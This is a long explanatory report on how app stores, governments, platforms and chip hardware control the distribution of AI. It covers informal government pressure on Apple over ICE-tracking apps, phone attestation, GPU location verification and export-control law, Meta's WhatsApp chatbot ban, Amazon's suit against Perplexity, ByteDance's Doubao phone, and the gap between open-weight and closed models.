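The more serious worry is that governments could ask for the same system to detect other material. Apple announced in 2021 that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child abuse before uploading them to iCloud, and dropped the plan the following year after critics warned of this risk. Apple later gave a similar reason for its decision. A nudity filter that runs only on the phone and sends no reports is much less dangerous than a system that alerts the police, but an update could make it block political symbols too, and the user might see only that a picture had failed to load.

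### ICEBlock and the limits on informal pressure

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people report sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Its removal is the best recent example of how officials can get an app out of a store without a statute or an order, though it wasn't an AI app.

Joshua Aaron, a software developer, released ICEBlock in April 2025. On 2 October, Apple removed it and similar apps. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, announced that she had "reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had done so. In a statement quoted in Tsai (2025), *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, Apple cited information from law enforcement about the app's safety risks.

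The safety concern had some basis. A week earlier, a gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas, killing two detainees. In a July 2026 letter to Representative Jamie Raskin, Apple said it removed the app because of concerns about agents' safety after the shooting, including some raised by the Trump administration (Sellers, 2026, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*). Someone planning an attack could use a live map of agents' locations, but people could also use it to avoid arrest, watch what officers did or keep away from trouble. Tsai notes that, as far as he knows, such an app isn't illegal.

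Apple may have had its own reasons too. Tsai points out that Apple already banned apps that let drivers warn each other about police checks for drunk driving. In 2019, it removed HKmap Live, which protesters in Hong Kong used to track the police. HKmap Live had a website that iPhone users could add to their home screens, but ICEBlock had no website or Android version, so its removal from Apple's store cut it off from all new users.

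#### What the Supreme Court forbids

The legal limit comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a unanimous Supreme Court decision of 30 May 2024. Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, wanted them to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she privately told insurance executives that she would be less interested in pursuing their other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups.

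The US Supreme Court held that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies not to carry it, but may not coerce a company into suppressing it for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) calls this a fine line between convincing and coercing. Courts ask whether a reasonable person could understand an official's words, in context, as a threat of government action. They consider the official's power over the company, what the official said and how the company reacted.

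Bondi's demand to Apple looks bad on two of these points. The attorney general can investigate and prosecute Apple, and Apple removed ICEBlock on the day she asked. It is much less clear what she and other officials said to Apple in private. In the *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the government argues that Aaron has only speculated about those conversations and has identified no threat. It adds that Apple found that ICEBlock had violated Apple's own guidelines.

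That last argument relies on another Supreme Court decision from 2024, *Murthy v. Missouri*, about officials who had urged social media companies to remove posts. People who sue over such pressure must connect a particular official's conduct to the removal of their own speech, and courts must consider whether the company had independent reasons to act. Plaintiffs who want to stop future pressure must also show that it is likely to continue. When an app store removes an app, that connection is hard to prove because Apple's guidelines are broad enough to justify removing many apps, and the developer usually can't see what an official told Apple.

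Aaron sued in December 2025. He says he dropped his plans for an Android version after four officials publicly warned that he was under investigation. By mid-November 2026, the judge had not ruled on the government's request to dismiss the case.

#### An app that showed no live locations

Another developer, Mark Hodges of Indiana, had more success in court. He created Eyes Up, an archive of user-submitted videos of ICE operations. The app doesn't show agents' live locations, and Hodges says his company checks each video before publishing it. Apple still removed the app under a guideline against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content" and rejected his appeal, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026).

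Hodges sued with Kassandra Rosado, who had run a group about ICE sightings until Facebook disabled it. In April 2026, Judge Jorge Alonso found that officials' "thinly veiled threats" had probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. His *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred the government from putting "formal or informal" pressure on Apple to suppress Eyes Up and required it to notify Apple of the ruling. The government settled in November and accepted a permanent injunction.

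The government's safety argument is much weaker for Eyes Up, which archived videos of officers' conduct, than for ICEBlock, which showed where officers were. A video of an arrest made a month ago gives an attacker little help. A statute written to protect officers would have had to define which apps were dangerous, and a court could have considered whether an archive met that definition. Informal pressure led to the removal of both apps without a statutory definition or that review.

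The victory also came too late to undo the damage. The judge couldn't order Apple to restore the app, because Apple has its own right to decide what to carry. *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, therefore argues that the government had already won by keeping the services offline for months. This is slightly too strong for Eyes Up, which people could still get from its website and Google Play, but it describes ICEBlock's position well. Similarly, after the NRA won in the Supreme Court, an appeals court dismissed its claim for damages against Vullo in 2025 because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

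#### What this means for AI apps

The same rule would apply if officials tried to get a chatbot removed because they disliked its answers, but it would not prevent every demand. The three senators who asked Apple and Google to remove Grok couldn't prosecute or fine either company on their own, and their complaint concerned sexualised images of real people, some of which were illegal. A similar letter from the attorney general about the political views in Grok's answers would be far more likely to count as coercion.

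The rule protects people much less when the distributor owns the assistant they use. When Apple removed ICEBlock, its developer, Aaron, noticed and could sue. If an official persuaded Apple to stop Siri from answering questions about immigration raids, Apple could do it overnight by changing the system prompt or a filter. No outside developer would lose an app, and users would have little reason to suspect government involvement. Apple could go to court itself, but a company that depends on the administration for tariff relief or merger approval may prefer to comply.

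## What device and chip hardware can enforce

Removing an app from a store usually leaves installed copies working, but a device can also block software already installed on it. In January 2019, Apple found that Facebook had misused a certificate meant for employees' apps to distribute a data-collecting app to the public. Apple revoked the certificate, and Facebook's internal apps stopped opening until Apple restored it about a day later.

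### How a phone checks its own software

When someone turns on an iPhone, the processor first runs a small program that Apple built permanently into the chip. The chip also holds a public key, which can check Apple's digital signatures but can't create them. The program uses this key to check the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. In this process, called secure boot, that software then checks the core of the operating system, which checks the rest of iOS and every app. If somebody altered the part of iOS that filters Siri's answers, the signature would no longer match, and the phone would not run the altered version because only Apple has the private key needed to sign it.

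Nobody can rewrite the first program, so nobody can remove the check, but Apple can't fix mistakes in the program either. In 2019, a security researcher published a flaw in it, known as checkm8. The flaw affected iPhones from the 4S to the X and let anyone holding one of those phones start it with altered software.

Other devices give their owners more freedom. Google lets people unlock a Pixel phone and install a different operating system, though unlocking it erases their data. Owners of most Windows PCs can turn off the start-up check. Many versions of Linux, a free operating system, run with the check on because Microsoft has signed the first program they load, so they still depend on Microsoft's key.

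### How a service can refuse a phone

Secure boot protects a phone by checking for altered software, but a remote company can't see whether that check ran. Attestation gives the company cryptographic proof that the device or program is in an approved, unaltered state.

Suppose a bank lets AI assistants pay bills through its Android app, but only on phones that pass Google's Play Integrity check. One customer has replaced the software on her Pixel with GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android. When her assistant tries to pay the gas bill, the bank's server sends the app a random number so that nobody can reuse a passing result from an earlier check. The phone's security hardware signs a statement about how the phone started, and Google evaluates the evidence. Google hasn't approved GrapheneOS, so it reports that the phone doesn't meet its standard, and the bank declines the payment.

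A phone running GrapheneOS may be safer than an approved one that hasn't had an update for three years. The strictest level of Google's attestation check takes recent updates into account, but a bank may choose a lower level. The bank could also examine the hardware's evidence itself and accept GrapheneOS, but relying on Google's verdict is easier. Attestation therefore gives Google influence over which operating systems people can use for banking, shopping and perhaps AI assistants, even on phones whose owners are free to install what they like.

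### Which models fit on a phone or PC

Hardware also limits what people can run, even when nobody refuses them permission. A model's parameters have to fit in memory while it runs. At 4 bits each, a common compressed size, a billion parameters take up half a gigabyte. The operating system and other apps need memory too, so the table is based on the assumption that a model can use half of the device's memory.

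| Device | Memory | Largest model that fits |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 15 (2023), which can't run Apple Intelligence | 6 GB | 6 billion parameters |
| iPhone 17 (2025) | 8 GB | 8 billion |
| iPhone 17 Pro (2025) | 12 GB | 12 billion |
| Microsoft's minimum for a Copilot+ PC | 16 GB | 16 billion |
| Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip | 80 GB | 80 billion, using only half |

At this size, Apple's 3-billion-parameter on-device model would take up 1.5 GB of memory and its 20-billion-parameter model 10 GB, which is more than an iPhone 17's total memory. Apple has to compress the larger model further or keep part of it in storage, which is practical because the phone uses only a fraction of the model at a time.

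Memory speed also limits how fast a device can run a model. To produce each token, the processor has to read all the parameters it is using. Memory in a recent phone supplies roughly 70 GB a second, so a model that takes up 1.5 GB can produce at most about 45 tokens a second, and one that takes up 4 GB about 17. An H100 reads its memory nearly 50 times as fast. Microsoft requires a Copilot+ PC to have an AI processor capable of 40 trillion operations a second, which helps the PC process long documents quickly and saves battery.

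These limits favour the company that controls the operating system. Apple and Google can load one model and share it among all the apps on a phone. A rival that brings its own 3-billion-parameter model needs another 1.5 GB of memory, and the operating system may close its app when memory runs short. Under the EU's July decision, outside models are to get the same hardware conditions as Google's on Android, but an 8 GB phone still can't hold five companies' models at once. A rival whose model doesn't fit has to send requests to a server, so it can't promise offline use or that everything stays on the device. This advantage largely disappears on a PC with 32 GB or more.

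### What a data-centre chip can prove

The larger models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run in data centres, mostly on GPUs (processors that perform many calculations at once) or similar chips. Nvidia, the largest supplier, says its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, can check a GPU's firmware and settings through a process called attestation. A program on the server collects measurements of both, and the GPU signs them using its own certificate, which traces back to Nvidia. Nvidia's remote service then compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on request. It works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older H100, although Fleet Intelligence can monitor that chip's health.

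Passing an attestation check shows that a GPU is genuine and its firmware is intact, but not which model it is running. Intel notes in its technical documentation that a GPU relies on the server's main processor to establish trust and manage the flow of data, so checking both is safer than checking the GPU alone. If the check also covers the server's software, a customer can refuse to send data to a machine with the wrong model or a missing filter. An iPhone checks Apple's servers in a similar way before sending them a Siri request.

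#### Where the chip is

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so American officials want to know where the chips go after a sale. The best-developed method for locating a chip, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), is to have a trusted server send it a cryptographic challenge and measure how long the answer takes.

A server can determine the maximum distance to a chip by timing its reply, because signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a busy network can also cause the delay.

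Answering the challenges proves where the key is, but it proves where the chip is only if nobody has extracted the key. A smuggler could copy the key to a small computer in Singapore, which would answer the challenges while the chip was elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the method might work on existing hardware, but says it is unclear whether current chips could resist a physical attack to extract the key. The same study considers chips that locate themselves using cell tower signals, which would require an antenna and perhaps two to four years of development.

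Developers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, according to Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who said Alphabet used something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell a chip in Singapore from one in Shenzhen, but not always from one in a data centre just across the strait in Malaysia. Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip would still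 pass every location test.

### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

When Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it described it as an optional program that could read data such as temperature, power use and errors, but not change how a GPU worked. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

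Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia hasn't given a start date, named the chips covered or explained what will happen to companies that decline. Nvidia also doesn't explain in its announcement how the tool determines a chip's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses data from the server and the delay in communications.

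The requirement should make it harder for a known customer to lose chips without anyone noticing. If a neocloud reports 1,000 GPUs on Monday and 900 on Tuesday, auditors can ask about the missing 100. But the software can't track those 100 if their new buyer never installs it, and it can't switch them off.

The Chip Security Act would put location checks into American law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, reports that the bill as drafted would allow evidence from data centre inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. Only the signals require anything new from the hardware. The Senate version, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it, was stricter. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* describes a requirement to build location checks into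 exported chips within 180 days, followed by stronger protections in later phases.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In July, Senator Jim Banks's office shared a report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it. The sponsors got the last approval they needed, from Senator Tim Scott, on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Act wasn't yet law when Faisal reported this on 4 December, but it has a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The defence bill's version would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.

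### Licences that expire

A regulator can use a location check to learn that a chip is in the wrong country, but the chip keeps working. An operating licence would make the chip stop or slow down unless someone renewed the licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a licence that names the chip, has an expiry date and is digitally signed by a regulator. The chip wouldn't need an internet connection, because someone could bring the licence on a physical drive.

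The limit could also be an amount of computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a budget of operations, after which it would shut down or slow severely until an outside authority approved more. An H100 working at a realistic pace performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or roughly 10²¹ a month. A licence for 10²¹ operations would last one chip about a month, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use up about 100,000 such licences. A government could stop the run by declining to renew the licences, an ability the paper calls a "controllable pause button".

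Licensing would be a crude way to control AI that people already use. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations to produce a token, so the same monthly licence would cover about 5 billion tokens of answers. A regulator who withheld the licence would block all users' requests to the chip, including harmless requests for recipes as well as dangerous ones for computer viruses.

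Congress may consider such licences next. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to stop improperly licensed chips from starting up. Newsroom America reports that Foster now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Under this bill, the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

Firmware on existing chips could enforce licences, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this enforcement very unlikely to withstand a government determined to break it. Security cameras and other ways of detecting tampering might help, but only if inspectors can enter the building that houses the chips.

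### Proof of what a chip has computed

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector in a data centre would find no such physical trace of a forbidden computation. The evidence has to come from the chips or from records.

H100 chips already have counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND analysis suggesting that designers could adapt these counters and add limits set by a licence. It also describes a more ambitious design in which a separate "guarantee processor", sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, monitors every instruction and data transfer. That would prevent an operator from hiding work or counting it twice, but the system would fail if someone broke the guarantee processor. The study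 also cites an assessment that such mechanisms are at an early stage, without working prototypes.

Another way to check a computation is to repeat part of it. An operator could keep a record of each request, the model that handled it and the answer. An inspector would choose some records at random, run the requests again on a trusted machine and compare the answers. If 1% of the records were false, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false record. Small rounding differences between chips complicate the comparison. The bigger difficulty is that an operator could leave a forbidden job out of the records, so inspectors would also want a trustworthy count of the chips and their operations.

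| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secure boot and attestation on phones and PCs | In everyday use |
| Attestation of data-centre GPUs | Available on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Available; the requirement for foreign neoclouds has no start date |
| Delay-based location checks on GPUs | Demonstrated |
| Operation counters | In the H100, but not as a limit on its use |
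| Licences that expire | Proposed |
| Guarantee processors | Proposed; no working prototype |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that mechanisms built into chips could reveal the most about a computation but face severe, unsolved security problems. Chips already sold would lack these mechanisms, so a verifier would have to find older clusters by other means. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that the American government could speed up development by giving Nvidia a defence contract and compelling it to prioritise the work.

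### Why hardware can't recognise a harmful answer

Even if all these mechanisms worked perfectly, they would establish only which chip or program someone is using, where it is, whether anyone has altered it and how much it has computed. Suppose a plumber asks a model for a polite letter to a customer who owes £200, and a fraudster asks for a similar letter to trick pensioners into paying a bill that doesn't exist. The same model on the same chip could write almost the same letter for both, using almost the same number of operations.

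Telling fraudulent letters from legitimate ones takes software that can analyse the conversation, the user's past behaviour and perhaps whether the business exists. Hardware can make that software difficult to remove. For example, a data centre could use attestation to show that every request passes through a fraud filter and that the operator hasn't replaced the filter with one that does nothing. If the filter misses half of all fraudulent letters, attestation won't reduce that share.

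Attestation is still valuable because it would let an outsider notice if a company switched off a safety filter it had promised to run. A company may be tempted to do so when the filter slows the service or annoys customers.

### Security, privacy and the off-switch

In August 2025, Nvidia argued that building kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its GPUs are in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as AI data centres, so an attacker who took control of an off-switch could do serious damage. This is a strong argument against a command that can disable any chip at any moment, but a much weaker one against a location check, which only reads information.

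Expiring licences fall somewhere between the two. A chip stops when its licence isn't renewed, without anyone sending a command, so a cyberattack or a dispute in the regulator's office could shut down a chatbot used by millions of people, or a hospital's diagnostic model. A thief who stole the regulator's signing key could also issue licences to smugglers. Long licences and several independent issuers would reduce the risk of accidental shutdown, but long licences also give a smuggler more time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a milder version in which the verifier can see what chips are doing but can't veto it.

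Foreign customers may suspect that a chip with tracking also has an off-switch. According to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, Chinese officials had already alleged that Nvidia's chips contained backdoors, and the original Chip Security Act left room for remote kill switches later. Supporters of the Act, such as the Center for AI Safety, argue that tracking would help American exports because officials who can check where chips go don't have to restrict sales so broadly. That is plausible for countries like Malaysia, where buyers might otherwise get no chips at all. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a reseller there who worries about delays for honest customers but would gladly install Nvidia's software if it helped them get approval.

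The Center for AI Safety also says that signal-based location checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. A simple delay measurement does reveal very little, only a rough distance and nothing about the user's data. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how busy each GPU is, and sends it to Nvidia. A neocloud might reasonably object to its supplier knowing when business is slow. Nvidia has published the program's code so customers can see what it collects, but Voltgrid News notes that the company hasn't said whether the American government will get the data outside audits.

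The industry has been less united on whether tracking can work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing and Nvidia didn't comment. Nvidia's November announcement makes his account easier to believe. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia made the announcement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate that smugglers were taking computers with its chips into China.

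## Reaching users through websites, messaging apps, direct installation and local models

When DeepSeek's app left South Korea's app stores in February 2025, Koreans could still open the chatbot's website. A distributor's power over an AI system depends on how many blocked users take another route like this. A simple formula gives the effect:

Fall in use = d × (1 − s)

Here d is the share of users who depend on the blocked channel, and s is the share of those users who switch to another one. As an invented example, suppose 70% of a chatbot's users depend on its phone app, the app stops working, and 40% of them move to the website. The other 60% give up, so use falls by 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The formula assumes that everyone uses the chatbot equally and that those who switch use it as much as before.

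Both numbers depend on the kind of block. At first, removal from a store affects only people who haven't yet installed the app. The value of s also depends on what people want to do. A website is a good substitute for someone with a question about history, but not for someone who wants an assistant to order dinner in another app.

Inattention matters less here than with defaults, because a blocked user notices at once. The developer can find d in its own records but can only guess s until somebody blocks the channel.

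### Websites and browsers

On a phone, a chatbot's website can answer questions and draft text about as well as its app, because the model usually runs on the developer's servers either way. The website can also use the microphone and camera while its page is open, if the user agrees. But it can't listen for a wake word when the screen is off, read what another app is showing, search data that other apps have stored on the phone, or tap buttons in DoorDash's app. Someone who wants help with a text message has to copy it into the page.

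Developers can make up for some of this on their own servers. If a user connects her email account, the assistant can look for a flight booking there instead of on her phone. It can also keep working after she closes the page, and it can operate a shop's website in a browser that runs on the server. These methods don't help with a service that exists only as a phone app.

Assistants that rely on the web lose less on a computer than on a phone, because people do much of their computer work in web pages. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas are browsers with built-in assistants that can read the open page and click on it. People can download both from the developers' websites, but an assistant built as a Chrome extension normally has to pass Google's review for the Chrome Web Store. On iPhones outside the EU and Japan, Apple generally requires every browser to use Apple's engine, the software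 that displays web pages and runs their code. Apple therefore influences what an assistant's website can do on those iPhones, even in other companies' browsers.

### Installing apps from outside the store

Direct installation, also called sideloading, means installing an app from outside the device's official app store. Android has long allowed it, but Google is introducing developer verification rules that require developers to prove their identity to Google and register their apps, even if they never use Google Play.

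The Android developer verification rules took effect on 30 September 2026 for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will start extending them to every country in January 2027. They will apply first to seven distributors, including Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and Xiaomi, and then, over several months, to every other source of apps.

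*Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that people can still install an unregistered app through what Google calls an advanced flow, which includes a 24-hour wait. Google argues on the Android Developers Blog (2026) that scammers rely on urgency, so a delay gives their victims time to think. After the wait, users can allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely, though they will still see a warning. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing a government identity document.

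Most people will notice little change, since Pogorelec reports that registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs. But this figure counts installs rather than apps, so the remaining installs could be spread across many rarely used apps.

Verification identifies the developer of an AI app but doesn't show what its model does. A verified developer could still offer a nudify app on a website, although returning under a new name would be harder after Google had closed the account. The rules also give Google influence over apps it doesn't distribute, because if it refuses to verify a developer, users can't install that developer's apps in the normal way on certified Android phones. A one-day wait will probably deter people who are only curious about an app, but not those who badly want it.

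The rules for iPhones vary by region:

| Phone | Other app stores | Apps from a developer's website | Who checks the app or developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android under the new rules | Yes | Yes, with a longer process for unregistered apps | Google verifies the developer |
| iPhone in the EU | Yes, since March 2024 | Yes, for developers who meet Apple's conditions | Apple checks the app |
| iPhone in Japan | Yes, since December 2025 | No | Apple checks the app |
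| iPhone in most other countries | No | No | Apple applies its full App Store rules |

The EU rules come from the Digital Markets Act, and Japan's from a similar law on smartphone software. In both places, Apple still runs a basic check, called notarisation, for malware, fraud and threats to privacy on apps from outside its store, but it doesn't apply all the App Store's content rules to them. In February 2025, for example, a pornography app called Hot Tub became available on European iPhones through another store, despite Apple's public objections. An AI companion app too explicit for the App Store might reach iPhones the same way. But Apple can also withdraw notarisation, as it did later that year with a file-sharing app, citing sanctions rules, so alternative stores weaken its control over content more than its power to block an app.

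### Meta's ban on chatbots in WhatsApp

People can talk to an assistant on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, as they would to any other contact, without installing anything new. Companies connect their assistants through the WhatsApp for Business API, an interface that airlines and shops also use to answer customers.

On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced terms that banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from this interface from 15 January 2026. The ban covered companies whose main service was AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*, so an airline could presumably keep its customer-service chatbot. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained.

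ChatGPT could easily survive the ban. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used it on WhatsApp, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users overall. Even if all 50 million had depended on WhatsApp and none had switched, ChatGPT would have lost only about 6% of its users. The danger was much greater for an assistant like Luzia, a Spanish product that began as a WhatsApp chatbot. If 90% of a small assistant's users were on WhatsApp and half of those switched to the assistant's own app, it would still lose 45% of its users.

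Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms while the authority investigated. Meta exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban. The authority had scheduled its investigation to end by 31 December 2026.

The European Commission opened its own case that same month. In March 2026, Meta let rivals back in for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. Even a small charge per message adds up quickly for a chatbot. At 5 cents a reply, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost the developer €30 a month, which is probably far more than a free assistant earns from its users.

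On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October 2025. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. The Commission had last used such emergency powers in 2019.

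Meta said it would appeal. It complained in a statement that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use for free a product that many European businesses pay for (quoted in Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This is a fair objection to permanent free access but a weaker one to a temporary order, since Meta had itself offered free access until it decided to exclude its competitors.

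Meta also argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban. The Commission rejected both arguments in its full decision, published later, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. So far, the Commission has found only that Meta appears to have broken the law, and the main investigation has no deadline.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

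An assistant that avoids phones and messaging apps still has to use other companies' websites. Perplexity's Comet browser can compare products and place orders on Amazon through a customer's own account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, arguing that it broke laws against computer hacking by having Comet identify itself as an ordinary Chrome browser instead of an AI agent.

In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned the ban on 4 August. It found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in the sense of those laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking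 Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The court ruled only on whether to keep a temporary ban, and Amazon's case can continue, so Rijo goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to make its site work well for agents. Amazon could still ask for extra proof that a customer is human, and it has commercial reasons to, because it sells advertising to people who browse its pages and offers its own shopping assistant. The court's reasoning may also apply less well to an agent that logs in from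 its developer's servers rather than from the customer's computer.

### The phone that other apps refused

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, tried to avoid depending on other companies' phones by developing one with the phone maker ZTE and building in its Doubao assistant. The phone, the Nubia M153, went on sale as a technical preview on 1 December 2025. Doubao could read the screen and tap buttons in other apps, much as Gemini does on some Android phones, so a user could ask it to order a milky tea and then just approve the payment.

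The next day, some users found that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app, logged them out after Doubao had operated it. Doubao gave up automating WeChat on 3 December, according to *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀* (符, 2026), a Chinese finance column. WeChat replied that it had done nothing special and that the phone had probably triggered its existing security checks. That may be true, since a system designed to catch stolen accounts and bots might well flag software that taps the screen. Users then had trouble logging in to Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, and some banking apps displayed warnings.

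ByteDance returned in September 2026 with a consumer version, a new phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, and a set of rules for automating other apps. Developers could refuse automation for a whole app, particular pages or particular tasks. For the first 30 days, Doubao operated other companies' apps only if their developers had agreed. After that, it could also operate apps whose developers had neither agreed nor refused, depending on how risky it judged them to be. ByteDance had in effect made permission the default, but developers could still refuse at any time.

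On 14 October, ByteDance listed 151 apps that had refused to connect to its Doubao phone assistant, according to the Chinese news report *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026). Tencent and its affiliates accounted for 65 of them, Alibaba's group for 23, the video company Kuaishou for 14 and the delivery company Meituan for 11. Banks also refused, as did the AI developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot. Users can still open all these apps by hand.

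吕 describes sensible reasons for refusing. A mistaken tap could send money to the wrong person, an assistant could read private chats, and automated play could spoil a competitive game. But commercial rivalry is also a plausible motive. If people ask Doubao to find the cheapest phone, they no longer see the products that Taobao would have recommended. Tencent does accept some automation. In June it began letting developers of the small programs inside WeChat open their services to AI through channels that Tencent and those developers control.

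The refusals took away much of what made the phone attractive. 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* notes that they cover most of the apps people in China use for messages, shopping, food, maps and banking. Doubao can still set alarms, answer questions about the screen and operate ByteDance's own apps. Deep access to the operating system did not let it operate the apps that refused, because the user's permission didn't override the developer's refusal. In the Amazon case, by contrast, the appeals court treated the agent's visit as the customer's own.

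### How far downloadable models trail

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a PC doesn't need an app store, a default placement or an account with the model's developer. The user writes the system prompt, and no distributor can later add a filter or replace the model. On a phone, an app store can still reject the program that runs the model. But both major stores carry apps that let people load models of their choice, and a reviewer can't know which models users will load.

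How much this limits distributors depends partly on how good the models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score on a set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

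Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, perhaps unintentionally, so the private tests may be more accurate. Even a model that trails by 10 months is good enough for most of what people ask an assistant to do.

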